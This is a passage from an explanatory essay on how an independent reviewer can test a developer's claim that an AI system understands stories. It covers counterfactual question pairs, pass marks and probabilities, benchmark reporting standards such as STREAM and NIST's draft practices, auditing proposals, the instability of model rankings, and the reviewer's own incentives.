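A reviewer learns the most by running a new test. She writes, say, 50 new stories, each with a yes-or-no question, and makes a second version of each story by changing one fact so that the answer reverses. She also writes other pairs in which an equally noticeable change doesn't affect the answer. Several people who haven't seen her answers respond to every question, and she fixes or drops any pair on which they disagree with her. The system reads each version in a separate session.

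She should fix the pass mark before running the test. If it is 35 of the 50 reversing pairs, a system that gets three quarters of such pairs right on average will pass about 84% of the time. A guesser, who gets a quarter of them right on average, will practically never pass. The 0.1 she allowed for a pattern matcher is therefore almost entirely her estimate of the chance that her pairs contain a shortcut she hasn't noticed. She can lower it by having someone else try to solve the pairs without the stories.

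She needs fresh pairs for the next version unless the developer agrees not to keep the ones she sent.

### What each kind of access allows

Few reviewers can take all of these steps.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What she still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures only | Recalculate the interval, compare the score with guessing, compare the claim with the questions | Whether shortcuts, leaks or selection raised the score |
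| Queries to the system | Remove the stories, reword questions, repeat runs, use her own pairs | What the training data contained and which other tests the developer ran |
| Full access | Search the training data, read the logs of every run, alter the system's internal representations | Whether the search missed a paraphrase or the developer withheld records |

If a reviewer has only the published figures, she should rarely change her estimate much. If the developer has also released the questions, she can give them to another model without the stories, since any system could find a shortcut in the questions. Query access is enough for most of the review, including the pairs that moved her estimate from 60% to 92% or 25%. With full access, she can also see the history of the score and test whether, for instance, changing the system's representation of whom Anna blames changes its prediction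 of what Anna will do.

### What the standards ask for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of benchmark quality, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. From an initial 46,114 papers, 29 experts assessed those that met the review's criteria. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These shares are approximate, because agreement between two experts assessing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

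Their eight recommendations apply readily to the 400 questions.

| Recommendation | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what "understanding" covers and score causes, motives and order separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that the answer format and long instructions don't cost points |
| Build a representative dataset | Explain how it picked the 40 stories and include reworded questions |
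| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which stories or questions came from older tests |
| Prepare for contamination | Look for the stories in common training data and hold some questions back |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the interval and justify the number of questions |
| Analyse the errors | Sort the 32 wrong answers and look for other causes, such as story length |
| Justify construct validity | Argue why right answers to these questions are evidence of understanding |

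Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as a worked example. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths but want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Inferring that a system understands stories because it answers questions about them has the same weakness.

The list is mainly for people who design benchmarks. None of its eight recommendations covers how many tests a developer ran before choosing one to announce, so a developer could follow them all and still publish the best of three results. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which is how the invented developer's test would have appeared.

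*STREAM (ChemBio)* is closer to the reviewer's problem because it covers what developers report about their own models. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several would expose gaps in the invented announcement. The developer would have to give a sample question and say whether it was typical, name the exact version tested, and state the number of runs. It would also have to say what result would count against its conclusion and whether it decided this before running the test, since a developer that names a failing score in advance would find it harder to call any score a success.

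STREAM measures only how fully a developer reports its tests. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a badly flawed test, as long as it gives readers enough detail to notice the flaws. None of its 28 summary questions covers tests that the developer ran but did not report. The standard applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, though its creators think it would be fairly easy to extend.

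Someone has to check whether the reported details are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors with secure access to internal records, staff and the models themselves. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and their findings would lapse when the system changed too much. At the lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

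These audits would cover claims about safety and security. The proposal includes harm from unreliable performance, so the audits might cover a claim that a system can reliably find the causes of hospital accidents, but they usually wouldn't cover a claim that it understands stories. Nobody would have a duty to check most claims about causal or narrative ability.

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging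 practice. NIST's list of updates in early December 2026 shows no final version, so the draft still seems to be current.

The draft treats the number of trials per question largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask evaluators to report how scores change when questions are reworded. They are recommending their own research framework, but the earlier evidence on reworded and repeated questions supports both requests.

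UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes, now called NAAIMES, finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The document leaves out several subjects, including how evaluators should build their own tests and how to interpret results (NAAIMES, 2026). The reviewer in the invented case needs help with both. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's start on the first, a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. Readers still largely have to decide for themselves how much a given score should change their minds.

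### Rankings instead of scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores. His best evidence comes from ImageNot, a noisy image dataset built to differ as much as possible from ImageNet except in size. When researchers trained the important models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

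The developer's 92% means little by itself to someone choosing between systems, who also needs to know how other systems do on the same 400 questions under the same conditions. That comparison doesn't settle the developer's claim that its system understands, because the best of several pattern matchers would also come first. On the Story Cloze Test, BERT beat earlier programs both with the story and without it.

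Hardt thinks rankings have become less dependable for language models. Outsiders don't know how much each model was trained on material similar to the test, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more of it. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. The reviewer would need permission to train the system, and the remedy can fail when a test's patterns are as easy to learn as CLadder's, because every model then scores near the top and the scores barely distinguish them.

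When a ranking combines many tests, the order of two systems can depend on which other systems are included. Suppose system A beats system B on two of three story tests and loses the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak systems that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither system's scores have changed.

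Kearns is more hopeful about combining tests, arguing that several imperfect measurements of an ability should give a better estimate than any one of them, as in psychology. But combining tests only averages out errors that differ between them, not errors they share, such as those from a leak or a habit of question writing. He also found that common statistical methods for extracting abilities from many scores often pick up little more than model size, and he proposes a method that separates ability from size. High scores on five story tests could therefore show that a system is large and generally capable without showing much about how well it understands stories.

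### The developer's objections

A developer may reasonably refuse to publish its questions because publication would spoil them for later use, but the reviewer doesn't have to take the score on trust. She can pick thirty questions at random and ask to see them, so that the developer can't choose the best ones. Or an independent body can inspect the whole set and publish a statement about it, as STREAM allows for sensitive details. A neutral tester can also hold the questions. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with models that handle both images and language, so it won't help with novels for now.

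Another fair objection is that the reviewer tested the system in a setup no customer would use, with a short limit on replies or reasoning switched off. Suppose a bad setup has a 30% chance of making any system fail her pairs. A system that understands then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and a pattern matcher with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A pass is as strong evidence as before, since 0.56 / 0.07 is still 8. But a failure now lowers her confidence that the system understands from 60% to about 42%, rather than to 25%. The reviewer can reduce the doubt by running the pairs in both the developer's recommended setup and a standard one, and reporting both results.

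The developer may also object that the altered stories are so odd that failing on them means nothing. The best evidence on this is the answers from the people who checked the pairs. If ordinary readers get 90% of the pairs right, the stories aren't too odd to follow, but if they get 55%, the objection is reasonable.

### The reviewer's incentives

A reviewer has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays them or must give permission for them to test its next model. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report, and readers have only METR's word that this didn't change its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't pick a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

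Unlike the developer, an independent reviewer can be biased toward finding failures, because a surprising failure attracts more attention than a confirmation. She can also report results selectively, as the developer might have done with its three story tests. Suppose she writes five sets of altered pairs and publishes only a set that the system fails. If a system that understands passes each set with probability 0.8, independently, it will fail at least one of them 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time. So she should register her questions and pass mark with a third party before testing and report every set she ran. She should also let the developer correct factual errors before she publishes, without giving it a veto.
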